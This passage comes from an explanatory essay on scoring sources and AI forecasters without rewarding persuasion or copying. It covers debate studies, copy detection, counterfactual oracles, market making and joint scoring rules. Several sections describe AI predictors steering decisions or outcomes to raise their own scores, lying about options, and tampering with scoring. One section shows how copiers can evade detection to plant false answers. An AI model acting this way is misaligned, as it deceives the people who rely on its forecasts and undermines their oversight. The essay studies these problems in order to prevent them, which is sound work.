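| Debate, weaker models | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Debate, models twice as persuasive | 6 | 4 | 88% |
| One adviser on the wrong side, weaker model | 0 | 2 | 12% |
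| One adviser on the wrong side, twice as persuasive | 0 | 4 | 2% |

The same training that helps a judge in a debate harms a judge with only one adviser. But the benefit in a debate depends on the assumption that truth gives a debater a proportional advantage. If training raised both cases to a strength of 6, the judge could only guess.

There is some evidence for that advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs, although arguing against those beliefs could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments. It also cites 2024 research in which debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and training the debaters to be more persuasive helped further. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately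 after a debate than after advice from a single AI, even when they already held strong views.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges benefited from watching debates and weaker AI judges did not. The debates had three rounds, and debaters had to defend their assigned answer to the end and could use rhetoric as well as logic. The same problem could affect reliability tracking, where a language model has to decide which of several disagreeing sources to believe. A cheap model could keep the cost down, but showing it both sides of the argument may not correct its mistakes.

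### When people act on AI forecasts

AI systems that forecast events seem easier to score than ones that argue, because their forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but developers don't always wait for the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that ForecastBench, a test for AI forecasters, scored unresolved questions against the forecasts of human crowds. An AI that looked up the current crowd forecast and repeated it would get a perfect result on those questions, even if it could not forecast anything itself. AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then, but this standard, like a proxy score, would not show the improvement.

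Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the AI the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the AI improves on it. Copying the crowd then earns no credit, as long as the final score comes from real outcomes that the AI cannot affect.

That second condition becomes harder to meet as more people rely on the same forecaster. Suppose a share *a* of the people on a panel consult an AI, and each moves a fraction *w* of the way towards its forecast. The distance between the AI and the panel's average then shrinks by a factor of

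1 − *aw*.

If 2% of the panel consult the AI and move 30% of the way towards its answer, the squared distance falls by about 1%. If 80% consult it, the squared distance falls by 42%, although the AI is no more accurate. Several assistants built on the same underlying model would increase this effect, even if each had a modest number of users.

Predictions can also change events. If a widely used AI predicts a shortage of a weight-loss drug, patients and pharmacies may stock up and cause one. Forethought's tracker would check predictions against what happened, so this one would score well. Even the part of the tracker that does not rely on anyone's opinion would then reward steering events.

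In a footnote, Forethought mentions such self-affecting prophecies and expects them to become a serious issue only if AI forecasters are very trusted. That seems right for elections and recessions, but far fewer people would need to believe a forecast for it to cause a local drug shortage or move a thinly traded market.

One way to keep influence out is to test forecasters on past events, which their forecasts can't change. Forethought suggests using language models that have no information from after a fixed historical date. This is difficult because later information leaks in. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "Wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. A model tested this way might appear to have foreseen events that the search results had hinted at.

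## Measuring how much agreement a source caused

Developers can test an AI forecaster on past events that its forecasts could not have affected. But the columnist's readers have already read her, so to separate her influence from her foresight, an assistant must estimate what they would have thought without her.

Readers may come to agree with a writer without being persuaded by her, because people tend to choose writers who think as they do. If she called the weight-loss drugs safe in March and her readers agreed by June, she may have persuaded them, or they may have reached the same view on their own.

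Suppose she persuades nobody. People who generally trust drug trials have a 70% chance of deciding by June that the drugs are safe, and everyone else has a 20% chance. People who trust trials make up 80% of her readers but only 20% of the people who never read her. By June, 60% of her readers will agree with what she said earlier, compared with 30% of the people who never read her, even though she influenced none of them.

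### Similarity looks like influence

Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that this problem is very general. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. In the paper's example, two friends, Ian and Joey, both jump off a bridge. Ian may be copying Joey, they may have become friends because they both like thrills, or the bridge may be falling down.

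If an unrecorded trait affects both whom people connect with and what they do, one person's earlier behaviour will help predict the later behaviour of someone they are connected to, even if neither influences the other. Shalizi and Thomas prove that researchers cannot then use records of behaviour to work out how much of this correlation comes from influence unless they make strong assumptions, even if they account for each person's past behaviour.

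Some researchers had hoped that knowing who follows whom would help identify influence. The columnist's readers follow her and she doesn't follow them, so if her views predict theirs better than the reverse, that might seem to show influence. Shalizi and Thomas tested this argument on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on each other. In about 77% of the networks, the estimates still differed in the direction expected of real influence, compared with about half expected by chance. The people named as friends had systematically different hidden traits from the people who named them, and this was enough to create the asymmetry.

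The problem disappears if researchers record the right traits. In the example above, trusting people agree with the columnist 70% of the time whether or not they read her. But researchers rarely know that they have recorded every relevant trait. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study by Aral and colleagues that matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 characteristics, and point out that a 47th could still explain part of the apparent influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that collecting such detailed data is very expensive, and that connected people also tend to share an environment.

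An easier check is to compare the columnist with a similar writer her readers cannot have read, such as a Danish writer with the same outlook and no English translations. If her readers come to agree with both writers equally often, the agreement is probably due to the readers' similarity to them. Any extra agreement with the columnist is probably due to her influence. This works only if her readers are equally similar to both writers.

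### Why a group's average doesn't reveal influence

Influence within a group is also hard to detect. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, calls this the reflection problem. In a simple version of his model, each person's opinion is

β × (the group's average opinion) + γ × (the evidence),

where β measures the influence of the group and γ measures how strongly people respond to evidence. If everyone in the group has the same evidence, they all end up at

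γ × (the evidence) / (1 − β).

A group with γ = 2 and β = 0 therefore reaches the same opinion as one with γ = 1 and β = 0.5, so we can't tell the groups apart from their opinions alone. Members of the first group respond strongly to the evidence and ignore each other, while members of the second respond half as strongly but double the effect by influencing each other.

Manski finds that researchers must know in advance whose behaviour each person responds to. Even then, the evidence has to vary within groups and differ between them on average. In a 1991 draft of his paper, he suggests that this is why economists and sociologists could continue to hold such different views about social influence despite the available data.

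### Showing a claim to some people and not others

An experiment can break the link between who reads a claim and who would have agreed anyway. A platform could randomly choose which users see the columnist's claims and later ask everyone what they think. Suppose these are the results.

| Group | Agreement |
|---|---|
| People who saw the columnist's claims | 70% |
| People who did not see the columnist's claims | 45% |
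| People asked about a typical source's claims without seeing them | 40% |

Random assignment makes the first two groups alike on average in everything except exposure, even in traits nobody recorded. The columnist's 30-point lead over a typical source therefore consists of 25 points of influence and 5 of anticipation. An assistant meant to reward foresight should credit her with only the 5 points, and even those might come from conformity.

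The 25 points include agreement from people she misled and from people to whom she explained the evidence well. The 25 points are also a lower limit on her performative power over this panel, because a different claim might have moved the panel further.

Anticipation is harder to measure precisely. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the 25 points is only about 4 points for a given set of claims. But the 5-point lead also depends on which claims she happened to make. If unexposed agreement varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 25 points, even 100 claims leave a margin of error of about 5 points, no matter how many people are in each group.

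Leakage is a more serious problem, because some people who did not see the claims will hear about them from people who did. If a share *l* of the supposedly unexposed group hears the claims this way and finds them just as persuasive, the measured difference is only (1 − *l*) times the true influence.

| Unexposed people who heard the claims anyway | True influence | Agreement if nobody had seen the claims |
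|---|---|---|
| None | 25 points | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 28 points | 42% |
| 1 in 6 | 30 points | 40% |
| 1 in 4 | 33 points | 37% |

If one in six heard the claims, the columnist has no lead in anticipation. Leakage makes influence look like foresight, and it is probably worst for famous sources, because people repeat their claims most.

The platform could reduce leakage by randomly assigning whole towns or groups of friends instead of individuals. This leaves fewer independent units to compare, so the estimate becomes less precise. Some leakage also remains, because national news reaches every town.

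Even without leakage into the unexposed group, an experiment on individuals may not measure the effect of exposing everyone. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) point out in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that when people affect each other, changing the prediction for one person has a different effect from changing it for everyone. For example, someone who reads that the drugs are safe may drop the idea after mentioning it to a sceptical friend who hasn't read it, but if both have read it, they may convince each other.

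An AI assistant could run this kind of experiment fairly easily by varying at random which commentators it cites. The experiment would have to measure earlier changes of opinion, because nobody could hide a columnist's work from a control group for the thirty years it takes to learn whether the drugs are safe.

### Learning from predictions already made

Existing records sometimes contain enough variation to replace an experiment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues examine when researchers can identify a prediction's effect on its outcome from data on people, the predictions made about them and what happened next.

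Usually the data cannot, because the same information always produces the same prediction. Suppose a bank predicts each borrower's risk of default as exactly twice their debt *x*, on some suitable scale. The actual risk is

*ax* + *b* × (the prediction) = (*a* + 2*b*)*x*.

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the risk is 2*x*, and half of it comes from the prediction, perhaps because the bank charges risky borrowers more interest. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, the risk is also 2*x*, but the prediction has no effect. The bank's records look the same in both cases, however many borrowers it has. Telling the cases apart requires data on borrowers with the same debt but different predictions.

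Random noise in the predictions provides that, and some organisations already add it to protect people's privacy. The records then show what happens under any prediction the borrower had some chance of receiving, but not under others. Banks have good reasons not to set interest rates at random, and regulators would probably object. Language models often give different answers to the same question because of random sampling, so a developer that logged those answers might already have useful data.

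A complicated prediction rule can also help if the direct effect is simple. If the bank predicts *x*² + *x* and debt itself has a straight-line effect, any curve in the outcome must come from the prediction. But if debt has a curved effect of its own, the method will wrongly attribute that curve to the prediction.

Categories offer another way to separate foresight from influence. If the bank labels everyone above a 50% risk of default "high risk", borrowers at 49% and 51% are almost the same apart from the label. A jump in defaults at 50% is therefore good evidence that the label itself causes defaults. It is weak evidence of the label's effect on borrowers at 10% or 90%, unless the label has the same effect on everyone.

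Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on real census data, to which they added artificial effects of predictions. When the predictions followed a fixed linear rule, including them in the analysis made forecasts under a new rule worse. When the predictions were noisy or rounded, or followed a more complex rule, including them removed the extra error caused by ignoring their effect. A small amount of noise was enough. Errors grew as the new rule moved further from the old one, so they recommend changing a model gradually. Because they created the effects, the tests don't show how well the method would detect unknown effects.

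The method works better for an AI system that logs its inputs and predictions than for the columnist. She may have talked to a doctor whose evidence also reached her readers, and no database will contain that conversation. The basic model also assumes that a prediction affects only the person it is about, but a column about drug safety affects a whole panel at once.

### Five sources and two copiers

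Copy detection uses the sources' claims themselves, without an experiment or a record of who read whom. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, gives an example in which five sources list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is always right. Sources 4 and 5 copy Source 3, and Source 5 adds a mistake.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
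|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |
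| Correct answers | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Answers that match the majority | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A majority vote gets three of the five wrong. Scoring the sources by agreement with that vote ranks Sources 3 and 4 highest and the only perfect source fourth, behind the worst source.

Shared mistakes are evidence of copying. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful sources will often give the same right answer but seldom the same wrong one. Teachers suspect copying for this reason when two pupils make the same strange mistakes in a test.

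Suppose every source is right 80% of the time, each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers.

| Two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Odds in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer | 0.2² / 10 = 0.004 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.161 | 40 to 1 |
| The same right answer | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768 | 1.2 to 1 |
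| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.2 × 0.356 = 0.071 | 1 to 5 |

If the questions are independent, the odds from each question can be multiplied together. Sources 3 and 4 share three mistakes and two right answers, which favours copying by about 94,000 to 1. Sources 1 and 2 share three right answers and differ on two questions, which counts against copying by about 14 to 1. These odds must still be combined with how common copying is in general.

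Identifying shared mistakes requires knowing the truth, and finding the truth requires knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate both in turn.

1. Estimate the probability that each pair of sources copied.
2. Give less weight to votes that were probably copied.
3. Estimate which answers are true, and how accurate each source is.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

If copying is certain, the three votes for Washington as the answer for Halevy count as 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24. After one round, the method puts Source 1's accuracy at 0.52, slightly below Source 3's 0.53. By the fourth round the figures are 0.79 and 0.48, and the method has all five answers right. By the eleventh they are 0.97 and 0.40, close to the true values of 1 and 0.4. The method must allow for copying from the start, because if it began by accepting the majority's answers, the copied mistakes would look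 like shared truths and give very little evidence of copying.

### When copying is hard to see

Someone who copies a very accurate source shares few mistakes with it, and so looks much like someone who checks everything. If both sources are right 99% of the time, each true claim they share favours copying by only 1.008 to 1, and a hundred of them by about 2.2 to 1. This matters little if an assistant only needs the right answer, but it makes copy detection weakest at measuring the influence of the most accurate sources.

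The 40 to 1 odds also depend on there being many equally tempting wrong answers. If nine out of ten mistakes are the same popular myth, repeating that myth favours copying by less than 5 to 1. Many of the columnist's disputes are yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, so a shared mistake on one of them favours copying by about 4 to 1.

Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, warn that shared tastes or politics can look like copying. Two science fiction fans may give every Star Wars film the same rating without having met. Influence can also produce disagreement, as when one film reviewer always contradicts another.

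A connection between two sources doesn't show which one copied the other, or whether both copied a third, but uneven accuracy is one clue. If the podcaster is right 90% of the time on subjects the columnist has covered and 50% of the time on other subjects, while the columnist is right 90% of the time on all subjects, the podcaster is probably the copier.

Dates can also help distinguish copying from independent research. In an example from Berti-Equille and colleagues, Source 1 keeps an up-to-date list of where researchers work. Source 2 looks out of date, but it published three of its entries a year before Source 1 did, so it probably did its own research. Source 3 published all of its entries a year after Source 1 did, which suggests that it is a slow copier.

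An earlier date is good evidence that a source didn't copy that entry, but a later date is much weaker evidence that it did, because an independent source can be slow. Some copiers also update so late that they no longer resemble the original.

### How well copy detection works

Dong and colleagues tested their method on author lists from 877 online bookstores, covering 1,263 computer science books. For 100 of the books, they checked the authors' names against the cover.

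| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Allowing for sources' accuracy but not copying | 79% |
| Allowing for copying but not accuracy | 83% |
| Allowing for both | 87% |
| Allowing for both, and for similar spellings | 89% |

On the 143 books where the fourth method and the majority vote disagreed, the fourth method was right on 119 and the vote on 15. A majority vote among only the ten most-copied bookstores got 58% right, so being widely copied was a poor sign of accuracy here.

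In simulations where four-fifths of the sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain vote, because they gave extra weight to sources that agreed with their own copiers. With the real bookstores, however, estimating accuracy helped even without copy detection.

*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared websites that reported stock prices and flights. According to *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015), sites in that study disagreed on 70% of the items, and copy detection corrected half of the errors that voting made.

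These results come from a favourable setting, where facts have checkable answers and many possible wrong answers. Even there, fewer than 1% of bookstore pairs had at least ten books in common. In *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014) compared 12 methods for finding the truth among conflicting sources and found that none was consistently best. They also argue that the checked samples in earlier comparisons were too small for reliable conclusions. With 100 books, the gap between 87% and 89% could easily be due to chance.

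People who know about copy detection can evade it. Dong and colleagues simulated groups trying to plant a false answer among 25 other sources. Even 1,000 sources that copied everything from one another failed, but six succeeded when half of their other answers were random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough if they copied 80% of the answers of an otherwise perfect source. Planting five false answers by copying such a source took more than 700 sources, but 100 or fewer were enough to plant 50 when the sources mixed in random answers.

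The same reasoning could help with language models. If two assistants cite the same non-existent trial of a weight-loss drug, they probably did not invent it independently. But the shared mistake alone would not show whether one developer had trained its model on the other's answers or both models had learned from the same false web page.

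## Scoring methods that do not pay for influence

Experiments and copy detection estimate, after the fact, how much agreement a source caused. A scorer can also design the score so that influence does not raise it. This is often easier, but each such design discards some information or requires facts that may arrive late.

### Sealed first opinions

The simplest method is to collect everyone's estimate before they have read anyone else's, and to score each source against the others' first estimates. In the example of one loud source and ten quiet ones, scoring against the final consensus ranked the loud source first, although she was the worst judge. Her expected squared distance from the average of the ten quiet sources' first estimates is 9.1, the same as if nobody had heard her. For a quiet source measured against the other nine, the figure is 1 + 1/9 = 1.11. These scores restore the true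 order, and their ratio of about eight to one is close to the true ratio of nine to one. Adding the loud source to the panel would raise a quiet source's figure only to 1.18, because hers would be one of ten equally weighted estimates instead of having 60% of the influence.

Persuasion cannot improve these scores if the panel has not heard the source. Sealing this week's estimates doesn't help if the panel members have read the columnist for years. The scorer then needs a new question or people who don't read her. A source can still guess what the panel will say, as in Reciprocal Scoring, so the panel's skill matters too.

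Sealing does not remove a bias that the panel members already share. Suppose the published trials leave out some late side effects, so that the columnist and the ten quiet commentators all underestimate the number of harmed patients by 3 on average. A pharmacist who has seen the missing reports does not have this bias, and her random errors are as small as a quiet commentator's.

| | Expected squared error | Expected squared distance from the sealed panel |
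|---|---|---|
| Quiet commentator | 10 | 1.11 |
| Columnist | 18 | 9.1 |
| Pharmacist | 1 | 10.1 |

The pharmacist is by far the most accurate and scores worst.

Panels of AI models have this problem too, because developers train the models in similar ways. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

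*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which here is about 3.5. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for another panel, which made nine judges worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. By the same formula, no number of extra judges with that correlation would be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones.

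Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. A scorer could likewise test a panel on questions with known answers. This would expose a general bias in the panel, but perhaps not one that affects only the unanswered question.

### What sealing loses

People usually become more accurate when they read each other's estimates and revise their own, and sealing the estimates prevents this. A scorer can avoid most of the lost accuracy by scoring the sealed first estimates, then letting people talk and using their final estimates as the answer.

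Even then, someone must decide what each person sees before revising. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) models two experts who each make a forecast, receive new evidence and make a final forecast. Their pay depends on how skilled their record makes them look once the truth is known. A decision maker eventually sees every forecast, but a platform chooses whether one expert sees the other's initial forecast before revising her own.

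If an expert learns that her colleague agreed with her, she may stand by her original forecast even when her new evidence points the other way, because she expects the forecast to prove right and make her look good. The decision maker then never learns about the new evidence. Sealing all forecasts avoids this, but Lukyanov proves that under certain conditions a partial seal leads to more accurate decisions. The platform reveals some agreements and no disagreements, so an expert who hears nothing has more reason to think her colleague disagreed. For example, if colleagues agree 60% of the time and the platform reveals half of those agreements, the chance of disagreement rises from 40% to 57% when she hears nothing. The best policy reveals just enough agreements that even a less able expert who hears nothing will follow new evidence that conflicts with her original forecast.

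The benefit is small. In one illustrative case, the policy produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than full disclosure does. When one kind of mistake is nine times as bad as the other, complete sealing can be better. The result also assumes that the experts' first forecasts are informative. The model has another equilibrium in which everyone ignores their evidence, and no disclosure policy helps in that case.

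### Forecasts that nobody reads

Sealing works for a panel that the scorer can control, but an AI system whose forecasts millions of people read needs a different method. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", which is scored only on forecasts that nobody sees.

1. The AI forecasts some quantity, such as a company's profit.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, to hide the forecast from everyone.
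3. If the draw hides the forecast, an automated system waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the AI's reward is zero, and people read the forecast.

The AI therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. When it forecasts a panel's verdict, it is rewarded for anticipating the verdict but not for influencing it. The columnist who did best by claiming certainty she didn't have would no longer gain by exaggerating. If the panel has a 60% chance of calling the drugs safe when it doesn't see her forecast, she does best by reporting 60%.

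The drawback is that a forecast may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 with the forecast hidden earned 7.8 when a forecast of 6 was made public. Only a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true. Someone deciding whether to invest would want that forecast, even though 6 is the one to use for scoring foresight.

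The method also needs a lot of data. If the draw hides 1% of forecasts, the AI must make 100,000 forecasts to get 1,000 scores, and its users lose 1,000 answers. For a kind of question that comes up 20 times a year, it would get one score every five years. Hiding more forecasts would produce scores faster, but users could miss an important warning, such as one about a pandemic. They would be tempted to exempt important questions, and an AI that could recognise those questions would then have no scored examples of them. Some outcomes can also be observed only if somebody acts. For example, an AI can learn to predict whether a treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment when the forecast stays hidden.

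The draw must be random and come after the forecast. Wei Dai explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) that the AI then cannot tell which cases will be scored, so good behaviour on the scored cases should carry over to the rest. Dai adds that training may still produce a system that pursues some other goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee also depends on the AI being unable to tamper with the scoring system.

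### How hidden forecasts leak

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that users who still want an answer may rephrase a question whose answer the draw has hidden. The AI's reply to the new version, which is essentially the same forecast, then affects the outcome used to score the hidden one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking another oracle the same question for this reason.

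Several companies with their own oracles could unintentionally recreate the problem. In Rubi and Johannes's example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but takes account of the other's. If two such oracles made forecasts about the fictional company, and investors responded to either forecast alone as they did to the network's, one oracle would predict 7.8 in response to a forecast of 6. The other would then predict 8.88, and the forecasts would keep rising towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that hiding was supposed to prevent. A shared random draw that hid all their forecasts on a question together would solve this, but competitors would have to cooperate.

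More recent proposals try to avoid hiding real answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI how likely an event is on the assumption that its answer has no influence, perhaps because someone deletes it immediately. Users still get every answer, but if the assumption contradicts what the AI has learned, any probability could appear valid.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on fixed data, so that the effects of its published forecasts never act as a reward. The data would record most texts as claims that somebody made rather than as facts, which should make it harder for a popular falsehood to pass as true. Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion must achieve but have not yet supplied an algorithm for it. The data would also still reflect any influence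 people had before it was collected. If the columnist had already persuaded a dozen commentators, the predictor would have to infer that their claims were not independent.

Rubi and Johannes raise a further doubt about training on historical data. The AI's forecasts never affected anything in that data, so training on it doesn't determine whether the AI will later predict what happens under the influence of its forecasts or what would happen without it. Randomly hiding forecasts does determine this, which is a reason to accept at least some of the drawbacks of hiding them.

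### Subtracting a rival's score

A forecaster can gain by making an outcome easier to predict. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes this gain by making predictors compete.

Hudson considers someone who asks what each possible action would lead to and then chooses one. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a treatment that works for 50% of patients and one that works for 25%. A lone predictor is scored only on the treatment the hospital uses. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the better treatment and 0.1875 for the worse one, whose outcomes are easier to predict. She therefore gains by claiming that the better treatment works for only 10% of patients. The hospital then uses the worse treatment and never discovers the lie.

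Suppose the hospital averages two people's predictions and gives each person the other's Brier score minus her own, so their scores always add up to zero. If one of them steers the hospital to the worse treatment, the outcome becomes easier for both to predict, and the gains cancel. If her lie doesn't change the choice, the hospital scores her false prediction against the outcome. For example, if she claimed 10% for the better treatment, the average would be 30%. The hospital would still use that treatment, and her expected score would be −0.16.

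Hudson proves that when both predictors know the true probabilities, in every equilibrium the hospital chooses the better treatment and both predictors are honest about it. The score gives them no reason to lie about the other treatment, but only a weak reason to be truthful. Any scoring rule that achieves this without favouring particular actions, outcomes or predictors must be zero-sum. The method also works with many options, because a decision maker can repeatedly split them in half and ask which half leads to the better result, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

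The assumption about knowledge is important, as the example shows when the rival knows nothing and always says 50%.

| | Hospital uses the better treatment | Predictor gets it to use the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score of a lone predictor | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Expected lead over a rival who knows the true rates | 0 | 0 at best |
| Expected lead over a rival who always says 50% | 0 | 0.0625 |

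The predictor again gains against the ignorant rival by steering the hospital to the worse treatment, where her extra knowledge gives her a larger advantage. Two copies of one AI model would have more equal knowledge, but they would also share blind spots, which neither would correct in the other.

Two predictors cannot both raise their scores by colluding, because the scores sum to zero. But if both owned shares in the company that makes the worse treatment, they could tell the same lie about the better one. Each would score zero, the same as for telling the truth, and their shares would rise. With three or more predictors and an averaged forecast, Hudson's proof requires either that the choice be partly random or that predictors be able to team up to expose a lie.

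Hudson also tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision maker, but models that competed did not. The ordinarily trained models predicted the chosen actions better, but their predictions across all actions got worse and the decision maker gained less. Competition also removed steering from models that had already learned it. The simulation used no real-world data. It is also much easier to list a hospital's treatments than the ways a columnist's readers might react.

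Subtracting rivals' scores also helps in contests with one prize, where ordinary scoring rewards exaggeration. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe one forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely and another who thinks it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports more than 90% instead, she wins whenever it happens. Their solution is a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning rises with her score minus the others' average. Honesty then maximises her chance, but on a single event the less accurate forecaster often wins. A version with one lottery per event, which assumes that nobody can affect the events, almost always picks the best forecaster over many independent events.

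### Separating the predictor from the persuader

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) allows persuasion but assigns it to a separate model from the one people will eventually use. One AI model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the process. Another tries to find an argument that will move the person as far as possible from that prediction. The predictor sees the argument and updates its prediction, and these steps repeat until the prediction stops changing. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the persuader.

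Suppose the predictor estimates that a doctor will end up 50% confident that the drugs are safe. The persuader cites a large trial, which would raise her confidence to 80%, and the predictor moves to 80%. The persuader can now gain by pointing out that the trial lasted only two years, which lowers her confidence to 55%. A misleading argument therefore has no lasting effect if a later argument can expose it. The predictor is not rewarded for changing the doctor's mind, and if its predictions settle, they describe what she would believe after hearing every argument that could change it.

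The persuader's objective must cover only its next argument. If it planned ahead, it could alternate between two strong arguments for each side and be rewarded for four large swings, even though presenting all four arguments together would have changed nothing. Hubinger suggests using the predictor to help check both models for this kind of planning.

The final prediction is still about a person's opinion, and Hubinger acknowledges that people may find some false arguments more convincing than true ones. The process may also never settle if there is always another argument that would change the person's mind. A reader who replied to the post adds that the person must reach the right conclusion from the arguments, whereas the judge of a debate only has to say which of two arguments is better.

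Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version on GPT, Qwen and Llama models. The same model played both roles, and its final judgment replaced a person's. Compared with their first answers, Qwen models improved by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points on each of five sets of questions. GPT and Llama models mostly gained between 1 and 5 points, but both got slightly worse on questions about justice. The gains may partly come from having more rounds to think. Gho and colleagues did not test persuaders that set out to deceive, which would be the more important test.

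### Paying for being right against the crowd

Another way to discourage copying is to reward a correct answer less when many others gave it. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) compares three rewards, where *z* is the share of people who gave the same correct answer.

| *z* | Fixed reward | Market reward (1/*z*) | Minority reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.11 | 0 |
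| 60% | 1 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 10.00 | 1 |

The market reward divides a fixed total among everyone who was right, much as a prediction market does. The minority reward goes only to people who were right when most others were wrong.

In their model, many factors of differing importance determine a yes-or-no outcome. Each person watches one factor and votes accordingly, and people copy those who earn more. With fixed rewards, almost everybody ends up watching the most important factor. With market rewards and 10,000 factors, people ignore 90% of the factors, and the majority is right only about 65% of the time, compared with 80% if people spread out evenly. With minority rewards, people earn money only when the majority is wrong, so they move to neglected factors until each factor gets attention in proportion to its importance. The majority is then right nearly every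 time.

Once the crowd is nearly always right, a minority almost never is, so few rewards are paid out. The model rescales the rewards to keep the average payment constant. To do the same, a real scheme would have to offer enormous prizes for very rare successes, and many of the winners would probably be lucky contrarians.

Mann (2022), in *Optimising Collective Accuracy Among Rational Individuals in Sequential Decision-Making with Competition*, applies a similar idea to people who choose in turn and can see earlier choices. When the reward for being right is fixed, 25 people who would each be right two-thirds of the time on their own tend to follow the early choices. On average, more of them are right than if they had chosen independently, but the majority is more likely to be wrong. The remedy is to shrink the reward for an option each time someone picks it.

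In this case the reward for an option should halve each time someone chooses it. If the first two people choose A, their choices make A four times as likely as B to be right, an 80% chance. But the reward for A is now a quarter of the reward for B, so the expected reward is 0.2 for both A (0.8 × 0.25) and B (0.2 × 1). The third person therefore does best by following her own evidence. When everyone does this, the majority is right about 96% of the time. The ideal reduction depends on how hard the question is, but Mann finds that a wide range of reductions still improves the majority's accuracy.

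*Scoring Probability Forecasts by a User's Bets Against a Market Consensus* proposes a related method, which scores a forecaster's probabilities by how much an investor would earn from betting on them against the consensus of competing forecasts. If the forecaster repeats the consensus, the investor has no reason to bet and earns nothing.

All of these rewards depend on ground truth. If a panel's later verdict decided who was right, they would encourage persuasion more than an ordinary agreement score does. The columnist could take a view that 10% of the panel shared, persuade the rest, and earn a market reward of 10 instead of the fixed reward of 1. Under the minority reward, she would likewise gain from having disagreed with the majority before she changed its mind.

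### The cost of ignoring influence

When ground truth is available, the same rewards can discourage people from sharing what they know. If a source is right when only 10% agree, and her explanation raises that share to 60% before the scorer counts, her market reward falls from 10 to 1.67 and her minority reward falls from 1 to 0. Sealed scores and hidden forecasts neither penalise nor reward her for explaining.

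Suppose the drugs will seriously harm 10 patients in a thousand, and the panel believes the number is 20. Two pharmacists each work out that the answer is 10. One tells nobody, while the other publishes her reasoning and persuades the panel to lower its estimate to 12. Scoring based on sealed first opinions gives both pharmacists the same score, although only the one who published helped anybody.

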